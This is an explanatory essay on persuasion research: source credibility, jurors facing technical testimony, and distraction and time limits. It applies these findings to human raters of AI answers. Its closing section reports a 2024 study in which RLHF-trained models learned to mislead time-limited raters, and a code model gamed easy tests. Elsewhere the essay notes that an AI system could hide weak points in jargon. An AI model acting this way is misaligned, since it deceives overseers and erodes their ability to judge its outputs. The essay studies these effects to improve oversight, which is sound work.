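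They could then divide the source's effect into a part that works through readers' thoughts and a direct part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that motivated readers rate the XT-100 1.3 points higher when the ambiguous description comes from Consumer Reports, and that their balance of favourable over unfavourable thoughts is higher by 2. Among readers given the same source, each additional favourable thought goes with a rating 0.4 points higher. The thoughts then account for 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points of the source's effect, and the remaining 0.5 is the direct effect. In the actual experiment, the source affected the ratings of motivated readers of the ambiguous description both directly and through their thoughts.

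A weakness of this method is that the researchers could assign the sources but not the participants' thoughts. Participants also rated the machine before they listed their thoughts, so some may have formed an opinion from the source and then written down thoughts to justify it. This would produce much the same results as thoughts that shaped the opinion.

*Sequential information processing in persuasion* (Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2022) sets out a stricter test with three criteria. People's thoughts must lean the same way as the cue, those thoughts must determine their attitudes, and the effect must disappear when people encounter the cue only after the content. The third criterion follows because a cue cannot change how someone reads a text they have already finished.

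They describe an earlier experiment that varied the order in this way. Participants read moderately strong arguments for a local traffic project, which came from either a majority or a minority. Those who knew beforehand that the arguments came from a majority found them more convincing and were more persuaded. The source made no difference when participants learned it after reading the arguments. This is better evidence of biased interpretation than thought listings alone, though people may also pay less attention to whatever comes last.

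### Later evidence

The later evidence on the XT-100 experiment comes mostly from studies with other topics and designs, though a direct repetition would be the best check. *“Biased” Systematic and Heuristic Processing of Politicians' Messages* (Chung and Waheed, 2016) reports that Ziegler and Diehl found a similar pattern with politicians in 2003. People agreed more with clearly strong messages than with clearly weak ones, whoever delivered them. When the arguments were of medium strength, people had more favourable thoughts about a message from the politician they preferred, and agreed with it more.

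Chung and Waheed ran their own experiment with 183 American students during the 2008 presidential campaign. The students read short statements about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Cuban embargo, each carrying the name of either their preferred candidate or a candidate from the other party. Among students with little interest in politics, the name affected attitudes directly. Among those with more interest, it affected their thoughts about the message, which in turn affected their attitudes.

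This matches the bias hypothesis, but it is a weaker test than the original. The researchers measured interest in politics instead of assigning it, and people who follow politics closely may want to defend their candidate as well as reach a correct view. The researchers also treated the statements as ambiguous because the issues were unfamiliar. They had no clearly strong or weak version for comparison, so the experiment cannot show that clear content would have removed the effect.

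Difficult writing may not have the same effect as mixed evidence. *Persuasion and Pragmatics*, a thesis from Miami University in Ohio, tested the "guru effect", the idea that readers interpret obscure material more favourably when it comes from a credible source. A credible source improved attitudes towards messages that otherwise left people fairly neutral. But the difficulty of the text had no significant effect, and the results did not support the guru effect. So the finding about the XT-100 may not extend to AI answers that are merely hard to read.

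A good source could even backfire if its arguments are clearly bad. According to the heuristic-systematic model's contrast hypothesis, an expert raises readers' expectations, and they judge poor arguments more harshly for falling short. Linne and colleagues tested a related idea using only arguments. They gave 206 people, mostly students, one argument for or against abolishing cash, followed by three more that were all for or all against. The strongest of the three came either first or last. They predicted that a strong argument would be more persuasive if it came right after an opening argument for the other side.

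After an opening argument against abolition, attitudes averaged 4.43 on a seven-point scale when the strongest argument in favour came next, and 3.83 when it came last. After an opening argument in favour, the order barely mattered (4.02 and 4.14). Three groups were also more negative than the group predicted to be the most negative. The planned statistical test was significant (p = .034), but the effect explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes. These results only weakly support contrast effects, and they provide little evidence on whether a respected source makes a bad answer look worse.

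### Is it a mistake to rely on the source?

If the arguments do not settle a question, it is sensible to rely on a credible source. This fits Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel, in which the source is one more piece of evidence.

The source would affect even an unbiased reader more when the arguments are ambiguous. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that the XT-100 is good, and that Consumer Reports as the source triples those odds while Kmart divides them by three. If the arguments are balanced, they don't change the odds, and the reader ends up 75 per cent sure with Consumer Reports and 25 per cent sure with Kmart, a gap of 50 percentage points. If strong arguments multiply the odds by 20, the reader ends up 98 per cent sure with Consumer Reports and 87 per cent sure with Kmart. The gap shrinks to 11 points, although the reader gives the source the same weight in both cases.

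A larger source effect on ambiguous questions is therefore not enough to show bias. Readers are biased if they count the source twice. Suppose someone who trusts Consumer Reports reads the balanced arguments generously and concludes that they favour the machine by two to one. If that person then triples the odds because of the source, they reach six to one, or 86 per cent, when the evidence supports only three to one, or 75 per cent. The generous reading feels to them like independent confirmation of what the magazine said.

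In the 1994 experiment, the source affected motivated readers' ratings both directly and through their interpretation of the evidence, as double counting would produce. But the two effects together may have given the source its proper weight. There was no correct rating of the XT-100 to compare theirs with, so the experiment doesn't show whether they overweighted the source.

The traffic experiment is harder to reconcile with purely rational reading, because an unbiased reader should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence whether the source comes first or last. But in the study by Darke and colleagues, motivated students trusted a large poll more than a small one, which shows that people can be biased by a cue and still be sensible about which cues deserve trust.

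An argument can also bias how people judge its source. In another study that Linne and colleagues describe, people read an argument for a traffic project and then learned that its author had some experience in traffic planning. Those who had read a strong argument inferred more expertise from this vague description than those who had read a weak one. This supports Kruglanski and Thompson's view that cues and arguments work alike. It also suggests that a good opening paragraph could make a rater more generous towards the rest of an AI answer.

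### A prediction for people who judge AI answers

These findings suggest that motivating a rater helps when the evidence can settle the question, but that the cue may still decide the verdict when it can't. A rater with more at stake might run the code and discover that the answer from the more famous company is wrong. The same rater might spend an hour on two forecasts of next year's inflation, find good and bad points in both, and still choose the one from the famous company. Ambiguous evidence could be a bigger problem for raters than for the participants who read about the XT-100. A participant with mixed feelings could give the machine a middling score, but a rater who has to pick one of two answers may let even a slight preference for the source decide.

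Researchers could test this by attaching a respected developer's name at random to one answer in each pair and measuring how much more often raters choose an answer when it has the name. Suppose that when raters have little at stake, the name increases this rate by 30 percentage points, both on pairs where the content makes the better answer clear and on ambiguous pairs. The prediction holds if raising the stakes cuts the effect to 5 points on the clear pairs but only to 28 on the ambiguous ones. It is wrong if the effect falls to 5 points on both, or if it stays the same on the clear pairs even though the raters were more motivated and had the skill and time to check.

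The researchers would have to decide in advance which pairs are ambiguous. They could show the answers without names to other raters of similar skill, give them plenty of time, and pick the pairs on which those raters split about evenly. Otherwise, anyone could protect the prediction from disproof by calling a pair ambiguous whenever a motivated rater followed the name. O'Keefe similarly feared researchers would reclassify arguments as strong or weak.

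Varying whether raters see the name before or after reading would show how it influences them. If it affects them only when they see it first, it is biasing their interpretation, and a developer could prevent this by hiding the name until they finish reading. If it has the same effect afterwards, raters are using it as evidence or to break a tie, and the developer would have to hide it until they have given their verdict.

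## Mock jurors and technical testimony: judges who cannot follow the content

The students who heard about comprehensive exams and the readers who assessed the XT-100 could understand the arguments, whether or not they cared about them. Jurors in a trial over toxic chemicals may care a great deal and still not understand the scientists' testimony. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested what such jurors rely on instead.

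The researchers recruited 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, 40 through newspaper advertisements and 14 from a retirement community. All were eligible for jury service, and a third had already served. Each watched one of four versions of an hour-long videotaped civil trial adapted from real cases. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company admitted that he had worked around PCBs, so the only open question was whether the chemicals had caused his illness. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company.

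Only the biochemist's part of the tape varied. In the simple version, he said that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice. In the complex version, he spoke of "tumor induction" and "hepatomegaly". The two versions had almost the same number of words, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed equivalent information. The biochemist's credentials also varied. The stronger set included degrees from prestigious universities, 45 articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. The weaker set included degrees from little-known institutions, a post at a large state university and far fewer articles. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used difficult language.

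Both theories predict that the credentials matter mainly when the testimony is complex. A juror who doesn't know that hepatomegaly is an enlarged liver cannot count it as evidence of liver damage, however much they want to be right. In the earlier formula, jargon reduces the weight on quality, w_q, but not the quality. The credentials remain as easy to understand, so more of the verdict depends on them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, similarly expected people who know little about a topic to struggle to assess the arguments and to rely on cues such as a message's length. They expected length to have little effect on people who could recall a lot about the topic.

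### The verdicts

The jurors gave their verdicts individually, without discussing the case. They also estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness and rated their confidence on a scale from −9 (complete confidence in a verdict for the company) to 9 (complete confidence in a verdict for the worker).

| Biochemist's testimony and credentials | Jurors | Verdicts for the worker | Average confidence | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
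|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, stronger credentials | 12 | 91% | 6.45 | 96% |
| Complex, weaker credentials | 16 | 64% | 1.28 | 49% |
| Simple, stronger credentials | 14 | 64% | 1.86 | 53% |
| Simple, weaker credentials | 12 | 83% | 4.17 | 70% |

Stronger credentials raised the estimated probability by 47 percentage points when the testimony was complex. They lowered it by 17 points when the testimony was simple, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effect of credentials changed significantly with complexity on all three measures.

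The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The percentages correspond to about 11 of 12, 10 of 16, 9 of 14 and 10 of 12 jurors, for a total of 40 who sided with the worker. The paper reports a p-value of .001 for the difference between the two groups who heard complex testimony, but the same test on these counts gives about .18. The p-value for the interaction between credentials and complexity also rises, from below .01 to about .04. The probability estimates support the prediction better, with the same interaction significant at p < .001.

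Even there, neither theory predicted about a quarter of the interaction (17 of 63 points). Credentials should have made little difference to jurors who heard simple testimony, but the expert with weaker credentials did better. Cooper and colleagues speculated that jurors expect a distinguished scientist to sound technical, and react badly when he doesn't. Another possibility, which *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* raises in a discussion of witnesses' credibility, is that high status can backfire by making jurors feel suspicious or inferior.

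Jurors' expectations could explain the results in all four groups. The distinguished expert did well with jargon and the less distinguished one with plain words, while both mismatched combinations did worse. The Jury Expert, a magazine on trial research, offers a similar explanation for findings on the gender of expert witnesses. Technical language may have counted against a woman because it clashed with a stereotype. If jurors in the PCB trial were responding to a mismatch, their use of credentials had less to do with their ability to follow the testimony than it appears.

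The experiment also lacks direct evidence that jurors failed to understand the complex testimony. People in a pilot test rated it much harder to understand than the simple version (9.33 against 5.20 on a 10-point scale), but jurors in the main experiment answered an average of 7.27 out of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, with no difference between the groups. Jurors may still have been unable to evaluate the testimony, since people can remember that a study reported hepatomegaly without being able to judge what it implies. But that inability is only inferred from the verdicts. The researchers also did not vary argument quality, so they could not test whether jurors who heard simple testimony were weighing its content.

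Credentials changed how often the worker won, but they did not decide the case by themselves. When both experts used jargon and the company's expert was better qualified than the worker's biochemist, most jurors still sided with the worker. When both used jargon and had similar credentials, almost every juror chose him, although credentials gave them no reason to prefer either expert. Something else in the trial favoured him, perhaps sympathy or the parts of the case that jurors could follow.

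Cooper and colleagues also report that jurors found the complex arguments stronger when they came from the expert with stronger credentials. That would fit the bias hypothesis, but the printed averages indicate the opposite if the scale runs as the paper defines it.

A real trial offers jurors some help that the videotape left out, such as cross-examination. However, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research. Cooper and colleagues suggested that during deliberation, jurors might realize they had relied on credentials, or might fall back on credentials to settle a disagreement about the science.

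### Highly paid experts

Jurors who cannot follow an expert's testimony may distrust the expert rather than defer. In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) ran three experiments in which mock jurors learned how much a witness earned for testifying. The first also varied the witness's credentials, and the second varied how often the witness had appeared in court. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified frequently. The third experiment compared simple and complex testimony and found this reaction more likely when the testimony was complex.

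So difficult content seems to make people rely more on what they can easily learn about the source, whether it counts for or against the source. This is partly sensible, since a large fee gives a witness a reason to please the client. But a high fee doesn't make the testimony false, and jurors who can assess it have less need to rely on the fee.

Later research has not always found that pay matters. JD Supra's *Experts Shoot Back at Hired Gun* describes a 2021 study by Cunius that found no direct link between an expert's pay and credibility. This casts doubt on the idea that jurors are generally prejudiced against highly paid experts. It would contradict the earlier result about complex testimony only if the jurors had also struggled to follow what the expert said. The original experiment had few jurors in each group and needs a large, direct replication, which neither line of work has provided.

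### Judges who say they weigh many factors

Professional judges know the law better than jurors do, but they also seem to use less information than they say they do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews several examples. Judges who set bail said they considered the charges and the defendant's criminal record, employment and local ties, but a 1975 study found that they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. Dhami then found a similar pattern in data from two British courts. US federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but they appear to use only how similar the marks are and how closely related the goods are.

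A judge who relies on only a few factors may be using content, such as the similarity of two trademarks, or peripheral source cues, such as a prosecutor's recommendation. A two-factor rule can also predict the decisions of judges who weigh more factors well, if the other factors usually point the same way. Still, the findings suggest that judges do not reliably report what influenced them, and the same may be true of a rater who reports having checked accuracy, clarity and completeness.

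### Is the difference in the information or in its difficulty?

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that experiments like these confuse the type of information, cue or argument, with how easy it is to process and when it appears. In all thirteen prominent studies of the two theories that they examined, the cue was easier to process than the arguments and never came after them. In the exam experiment, for instance, students learned the source from a short statement and then heard eight developed arguments. Students with little at stake may have relied on the source because it was short and came first, and might have relied on a short, early argument in the same way.

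Their unimodel distinguishes two kinds of ability that a judge may lack. Capability is the background knowledge that lets a person use information as evidence. A doctor, for example, has to know which pattern on a scan indicates a slipped disc before the scan can support a diagnosis. Capacity is the attention a person has free at the moment, which a shortage of time can reduce. Mock jurors who hear about hepatomegaly mainly lack capability.

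Kruglanski and Thompson tested the unimodel in four experiments on comprehensive exams. In the first three, students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a man called David Whittaker, then a letter he had written in favour of the exams. The résumé showed him to be an expert either in university curricula or in physical education for young children, and it was long enough that processing the source information took some work.

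In the first experiment, some students read that the exams might come to their own university, and others read that the exams would affect only distant universities. In the second, all the students had a stake in the outcome, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. The third repeated the second and added a two-sentence version of the résumé. The fourth gave no information about expertise. Students, some with more at stake than others, read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and the researchers varied the quality of each set separately.

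The table shows how much more favourable students were, on a scale from −4 to 4, when the source was expert or the arguments were strong.

| Experiment and information | High stakes, no distraction | Low stakes or distraction |
|---|---|---|
| First, one-page résumé | 1.17 | −0.53 |
| Second, one-page résumé | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| Third, one-page résumé | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Third, two-sentence résumé | 1.09 | 1.86 |
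| Fourth, two short early arguments | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Fourth, six longer arguments | 1.61 | 0.08 |

The long résumé influenced students who had a reason to read it and could pay attention, much as arguments had in the earlier experiments. The short arguments influenced students with little at stake, as source cues had. The third experiment is the most informative because it varied the length of the source information but kept the topic and letter the same. Distraction removed the expert's advantage when the résumé was long but not when it was short (p < .02 for the difference in pattern).

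These experiments have a problem similar to the one in the jury study. If students without the motivation or attention to read the résumé had missed its point, Whittaker's expertise should have made no difference to them. But in all three experiments, they leaned towards the non-expert's proposal. In the third, this reversal of 1.08 points came close to statistical significance and made up more than a third of the change in the effect of expertise. The unimodel does not explain this reversal. The fourth experiment also always put the short arguments first, so it cannot separate the effects of length and order.

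### What the defenders replied

The journal published fifteen commentaries on the unimodel, including ones by Petty, Chaiken and their colleagues. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) responded in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. The theories already contained some answers to the objection. Petty and Cacioppo had written in 1986 that the peripheral route can involve fairly complex reasoning, as long as the person does not examine the arguments themselves. Their model also lets source information serve as an argument, so motivated students who studied Whittaker's résumé could have been following the central route.

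Chaiken and two colleagues argued in 1989 that when an issue matters to people, they may look harder for useful cues as well as examine the content more closely. A larger source effect among motivated students is therefore compatible with the heuristic-systematic model. The model also implies that giving judges a greater stake may increase their reliance on cues if they cannot understand the content. For example, a rater who wants to be 80 per cent sure, but can get no confidence from a derivation in quantum chemistry, has to get it from cues instead.

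Dual-process theorists could also explain the results by biased reading, because Whittaker's letter mixed strong and weak arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this with the thoughts that students listed. The long résumé influenced students through their thoughts about exams in general and new arguments they came up with, not through their thoughts about the letter's arguments. The short résumé did influence them through thoughts about the letter's arguments, as in the XT-100 experiment. The evidence counts against biased reading as an explanation for the long résumé's effect, but supports the bias hypothesis for the kind of brief cue that Chaiken and Maheswaran used.

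*Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later defence of the elaboration likelihood model, concludes that the unimodel explains nothing the older model cannot accommodate, and that distinguishing between two kinds of process helps to explain when and how attitudes change. The first claim is probably right, but it is a limited defence. The older model can accommodate the résumé experiments, but it would not have predicted that a longer résumé would reverse the usual pattern, whereas an account based on difficulty would have.

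*Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (Kruglanski, 2020) describes the unimodel as agreeing with dual-process theories in emphasizing how much people think, and as departing from them only over whether there are different kinds of persuasion. The PCB trial cannot settle that disagreement because each side can explain its result. The simple and complex testimony were equally long, so the result came from difficulty rather than length. Dual-process theorists say the jurors lacked the ability to process the complex testimony, while Kruglanski and Thompson would say that the credentials were easier evidence to use.

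### Which information is cheap for this judge?

For someone who oversees AI systems, the dispute matters most when they are deciding what to control. Kruglanski and Thompson accept that dual-process models work well when a brief cue precedes longer arguments, as in many rating tasks. But they point out that in a trial, the cue can be longer than the argument. The two sides may argue at length about an expert's qualifications before the expert makes one short point.

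With AI outputs too, evidence about content can be easier to process than information about the source. A failed test is evidence about a program's content, and a rater who cannot read code can still understand it at once. A forty-page account of how a developer trained and tested a model is information about the source, and few raters will get through it. The effort required also depends on the judge. A pharmacist may spot the wrong dose in answer B immediately, while most people would have to look up the drug and redo the calculation. A standard list of cues would classify the name and the headings as peripheral and the dose as content for both of them.

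A better approach is to measure how hard each piece of information is to interpret. Researchers could show raters each piece separately and record how long they take to say which answer it favours and how often they are right. Suppose raters interpret a developer's name in two seconds and nearly always agree on what it suggests, but need four minutes to check a calculation and get it wrong 40 per cent of the time. The name should then have a large effect on their verdicts. If a worked check cuts the time to twenty seconds and the errors to 5 per cent, the name should lose influence even though raters can still see it. If the name keeps its influence, the difficulty of the calculation was not the reason for it.

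The jury experiment gives some reason to expect that simplifying the content for a judge would work, because simple language removed the advantage of stronger credentials without hiding them. However, the fictional case had no correct verdict, so we can't tell whether simpler language made the jurors more accurate. Information that is easy to use can also be wrong. Two one-sentence arguments swayed students with little at stake, while the quality of the six longer arguments that followed hardly affected them. An AI system that opens with a neat but false reason might benefit in the same way, and one that argues before a judge could make its weak points hard to check by putting them in jargon. Whoever simplifies the content therefore needs to be independent of the system arguing the case.

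## Distraction and deadlines: judges who lack the time to think

A pharmacist who could spot the wrong dose in answer B may still miss it while talking on the phone, or with only ten seconds to decide. Both theories predict that a distracted or hurried judge responds less to argument quality and more to cues. The evidence that such judges respond less to argument quality is much better than the evidence that they respond more to cues.

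### Why distraction can help a weak argument

Petty, Wells and Brock tested the effect of distraction in 1976. Students listened to a speech about tuition fees at their university while watching a screen and noting where any X appeared. The screen stayed blank for some students and flashed an X up to 20 times a minute for others. The speech contained either strong arguments or weak ones that were easy to rebut. As distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak arguments and less with the strong ones.

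Petty and his colleagues concluded from this crossover that distraction interrupts whatever thoughts a listener would otherwise have had. It therefore helps a weak speech, which mostly prompts objections, and hurts a strong one, which mostly prompts agreement. The crossover is hard to explain if distraction only makes a speech harder to take in, because both versions should then have become less persuasive. It also counts against the theory that people who work harder to follow a speech convince themselves it was worth the effort, since both versions should then have become more persuasive.

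Lost attention could still produce a crossover in one way. Suppose students who hear no speech average 4 on a seven-point scale, a strong speech raises this to 6, and a weak one puts students off and lowers it to 3. If distracted students hear nothing, both groups end up at 4, and the weak speech seems to have gained a point. Researchers can rule this out by checking what listeners remember, or whether the weak speech lifts distracted listeners above 4. Most people can follow a speech while noting an X every few seconds, so lost scrutiny is the more plausible explanation here, though it would be less plausible with a more demanding task.

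### Speeded-up messages

Playing a recording faster limits thinking time more directly, because the next claim arrives before the listener has considered the last one. In *Time compression, response opportunity, and persuasion*, Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran (1986) sped up advertisements in a series of experiments. Listeners paid less attention to the faster versions and had fewer thoughts about the product claims. Their attitudes towards the brand then depended less on the quality of the message and more on the credibility of the source.

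The theories predict this full pattern, but a follow-up study reproduced only part of it. *The Effects of Time Compressed Advertising on Brand Attitude Judgments* (Hausknecht, 1986) repeated an earlier study after correcting possible flaws in its design. Speeding up the ads again interfered with how people processed the message, but it did not make them pay more attention to other cues.

Fast speech can also be a cue. Smith and Shaffer (1995) played messages at 180 or 220 words a minute. At the faster speed, listeners distinguished less between strong and weak arguments, whether the topic was moderately or highly relevant to them. When the topic was moderately relevant, they also found the fast message more persuasive, apparently because the speaker seemed more credible. Speeding up a message in an experiment may therefore add a cue as well as reduce the time listeners have to think.

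Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, argued that most earlier experiments had compared too few speeds. They changed the speed of recordings digitally, without changing the pitch, and combined data from six experiments with 3,958 participants in total. Argument quality had the largest effect at moderate speeds. The effect was smaller when speech was very fast, and also when it was very slow, perhaps because very slow speech is tiring or boring. The evidence for this curve is modest (p = .031), and so is its size. The published coefficients imply that speech 25 per cent faster than average narrows the roughly one-point gap between strong and weak arguments by about 0.2 points.

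The listeners' own reports fit the idea that speed affects ability. Strong arguments had an advantage of 1.15 points among listeners who felt well able to follow the message and 0.80 among those who felt less able. Both theories predict a larger advantage among more motivated listeners, but it was smaller among those who reported more motivation. Their answers may partly reflect a good opinion of the speaker, because one motivation question asked whether the speaker seemed worth listening to.

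### Twenty seconds to read a page

Sparks and Areni, in *Style Versus Substance* (2008), criticized both methods because a distracting task can bring to mind ideas related to the message, and changing the speed of a tape can alter the voice. They limited reading time instead. In their experiment, 118 business students read a transcript of about 600 words in which a man recommended a computer scanner. Some had five minutes, while others had only 20 seconds, so finishing it would have required reading 1,800 words a minute.

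The strong version described a scanner that took 5 to 10 seconds per document and came with a five-year warranty. In the weak version, it took 5 to 10 minutes and had a 30-day warranty. The speaker was either fluent or hesitant, and the hesitant version had 48 additions such as "um", "I guess" and "isn't it?". The table shows the average attitude towards the scanner on a seven-point scale.

| Time to read | Strong, fluent | Strong, hesitant | Weak, fluent | Weak, hesitant |
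|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 5.68 | 4.42 | 3.70 | 3.04 |
| 20 seconds | 5.13 | 4.05 | 3.63 | 3.44 |

The averages resemble the 1976 crossover. With less time, attitudes were about 0.5 points lower after strong arguments and about 0.2 points higher after weak ones, so the effect of argument quality shrank from about 1.7 points to 1.1. This evidence is only suggestive, because the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for that reduction.

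Sparks and Areni expected style to matter more to hurried readers, but its effect was about 1.0 points when readers had five minutes and 0.6 when they had 20 seconds, a difference that was not significant. Someone who skims a transcript also skims the hesitations in it, whereas a rater can read a developer's name above an AI answer in a second. A deadline may therefore shift weight towards labels and layout more than towards tone, because raters have to read the text to notice its tone.

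When readers had plenty of time, the hesitations also distracted them. When the speaker was hesitant rather than fluent, the number of thoughts they listed about the arguments fell from about 3.5 to 1.4, while the number about the speaker rose from 0.7 to 2.9. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the students had to judge whether the testimonial would suit a real advertisement.

A cue can decide a verdict even if its own weight stays the same, because the judge may give less weight to quality. In the earlier dosing example, the careful judge chose the correct answer 89 per cent of the time. Suppose a deadline lowers this judge's weight on quality from 1.5 to 0.3 and leaves the weight on polish at 0.3. The log-odds are then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the judge is right 43 per cent of the time. If the weight on polish also rises to 0.8, accuracy drops to 14 per cent. A deadline can therefore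 do serious damage even if the second half of the prediction, that cues gain weight, is false, but the damage is much greater if it is true. The larger loss is most likely on unfamiliar questions, because Kumkale and colleagues found that the source mattered most to people with no earlier opinion and little knowledge.

### Judging headlines fast and then slowly

There is no correct attitude towards a scanner, so these experiments cannot show whether hurried judges make more mistakes. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used news headlines, which are true or false. In their main experiment, 1,012 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw 16 headlines from social media and said whether each one accurately described something that had happened. Half of the headlines were true, and both the true and the false headlines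 were split evenly between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans.

About 600 participants answered twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and nothing to remember. The other 400 or so answered only once, without a time limit.

Among people who answered twice, the extra time reduced belief in false headlines and did not change belief in true ones, whether or not a headline suited their politics. The second answers were as partisan as the first (p = .96), although some psychologists had argued that people use extra thought to defend their own side. However, the XT-100 experiment found bias when the evidence was ambiguous, and Bago and colleagues did not vary how ambiguous the headlines were.

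Compared with people who answered only once, the hurried participants believed more false headlines of either political slant and fewer true headlines that went against their politics. Time seems to have helped with those true headlines too. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had already given a quick answer were still worse at telling true from false than people who had taken their time from the start. An earlier test with politically neutral headlines had a similar result. Asking a rater for a quick verdict and then inviting them to reconsider may therefore work less well than giving them time from the start.

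Two studies found that people with less time were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but hurried judges may not become more gullible in general. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, time pressure lowered accuracy from 72.7 to 69.6 per cent but barely changed how inclined people were to call a headline true. Hurried participants in the study by Bago and colleagues were more inclined to believe false headlines, but they had a memory task as well as a deadline.

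### Three effects of a deadline

A deadline can reduce how much a judge reads, how much of it they check, or how confident they want to be before stopping. Each problem needs a different remedy. Shorter answers help a judge who cannot finish reading. A worked calculation or a test result helps a judge who reads everything but has no time to verify it. Neither helps much when a judge takes the deadline as a sign that a rough verdict is enough, because that judge could have checked more and chose not to.

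In Chaiken's terms, this last rater has a lower sufficiency threshold, which is a matter of motivation, not ability. A rater who runs out of time before reaching the threshold knows the verdict is uncertain, but a rater whose threshold has dropped is satisfied with theirs.

Distraction experiments are best at detecting whether people check arguments less, because everyone hears the whole speech at normal speed. Speeded-up advertisements reduced both attention and thinking, so their effects could come from missed content, unchecked content or both. Students given the 20-second limit clearly read less. They answered 1.1 of five multiple-choice questions about the arguments correctly, compared with 3.4 for the others, and their correct answers tended to concern the first two arguments. It is therefore hard to say how well they checked what they did read. The result also suggests that a hurried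 rater would catch errors in the opening lines of an answer more often than errors near the end.

The seven-second deadline matched the average time people had needed to read a headline in a pretest. Many participants could therefore finish reading but had little time left to think, so the deadline and memory task probably interfered with checking the headline more than with reading it. The experiment cannot separate the two effects completely, because the second attempt, which had no deadline or memory task, also let people reread the headline.

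None of these experiments measured how sure people wanted to be. A new experiment could do so by setting a time limit that nobody reaches. Suppose raters with unlimited time spend an average of 90 seconds on each pair of answers, and hardly any need more than three minutes. If a four-minute limit cuts the average to 60 seconds, the raters have not run out of time. If they also say that they are less sure of their verdicts but content to submit them, the limit has reduced how sure they want to be before they decide. In that case, a developer who sets a generous time limit for paid raters could still get less careful verdicts.

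### When more time does not help

Extra time, or extra computation for an AI judge, helps only if the judge has some way to check the claim. Participants in the headline study could use their knowledge of politics and their sense of what was plausible. They also took a short test with questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Bago and colleagues found that high scorers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and that this advantage was larger when people had had time to think. This fits the idea that time helps judges more if they can use it well, although the researchers measured this skill rather than assigning it.

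Comparing a rater's fast and slow verdicts can understate how much extra time helps, because the slow verdicts may come from harder questions. Suppose a rater takes 20 seconds on easy pairs and gets 95 per cent right, and takes 90 seconds on hard pairs and gets 65 per cent right. The slow verdicts are less accurate, even if the same rater would have got only 50 per cent of the hard pairs right in 20 seconds.

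*Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports that people made more mistakes matching faces when given a target time of one second than when given two or four seconds. They overran the one-second target on about a quarter of trials, and those late answers were no less accurate than the others. The researchers had expected people to take longer over the faces that needed it. An analyst who looked only at how long each answer took could conclude that time made no difference, although the tightest limit had clearly lowered accuracy. Measuring how time affects raters requires assigning different limits at random and comparing accuracy on the same questions.

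## Paid raters with a bonus and a time limit

People paid to judge AI answers may have good reason to be right but too little time to make sure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put raters in this position to test whether training on human-style feedback makes a model's answers better or only more convincing.

For a question-answering task, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each rater saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Their pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong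 verdict to $9 for a fully confident correct one. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round, including some who blindly agreed with the model, so these raters were probably more careful than most.

The raters judged outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on users' comparisons of answers on the public site Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests.

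| Task and reward | Approval (change in points) | Correctness (change in points) | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is how often raters accepted the output. The false-positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong one, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The figure for correctness with the general reward comes from *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment.

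With the general reward, almost all of the 9.4 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every approved wrong answer twice and every correct answer once, so the share of answers that were both wrong and approved is (approval + error − correctness) / 2. This share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, false positives rose much less, so the human-style reward seems to be responsible for the rise.

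### A flaw in the training

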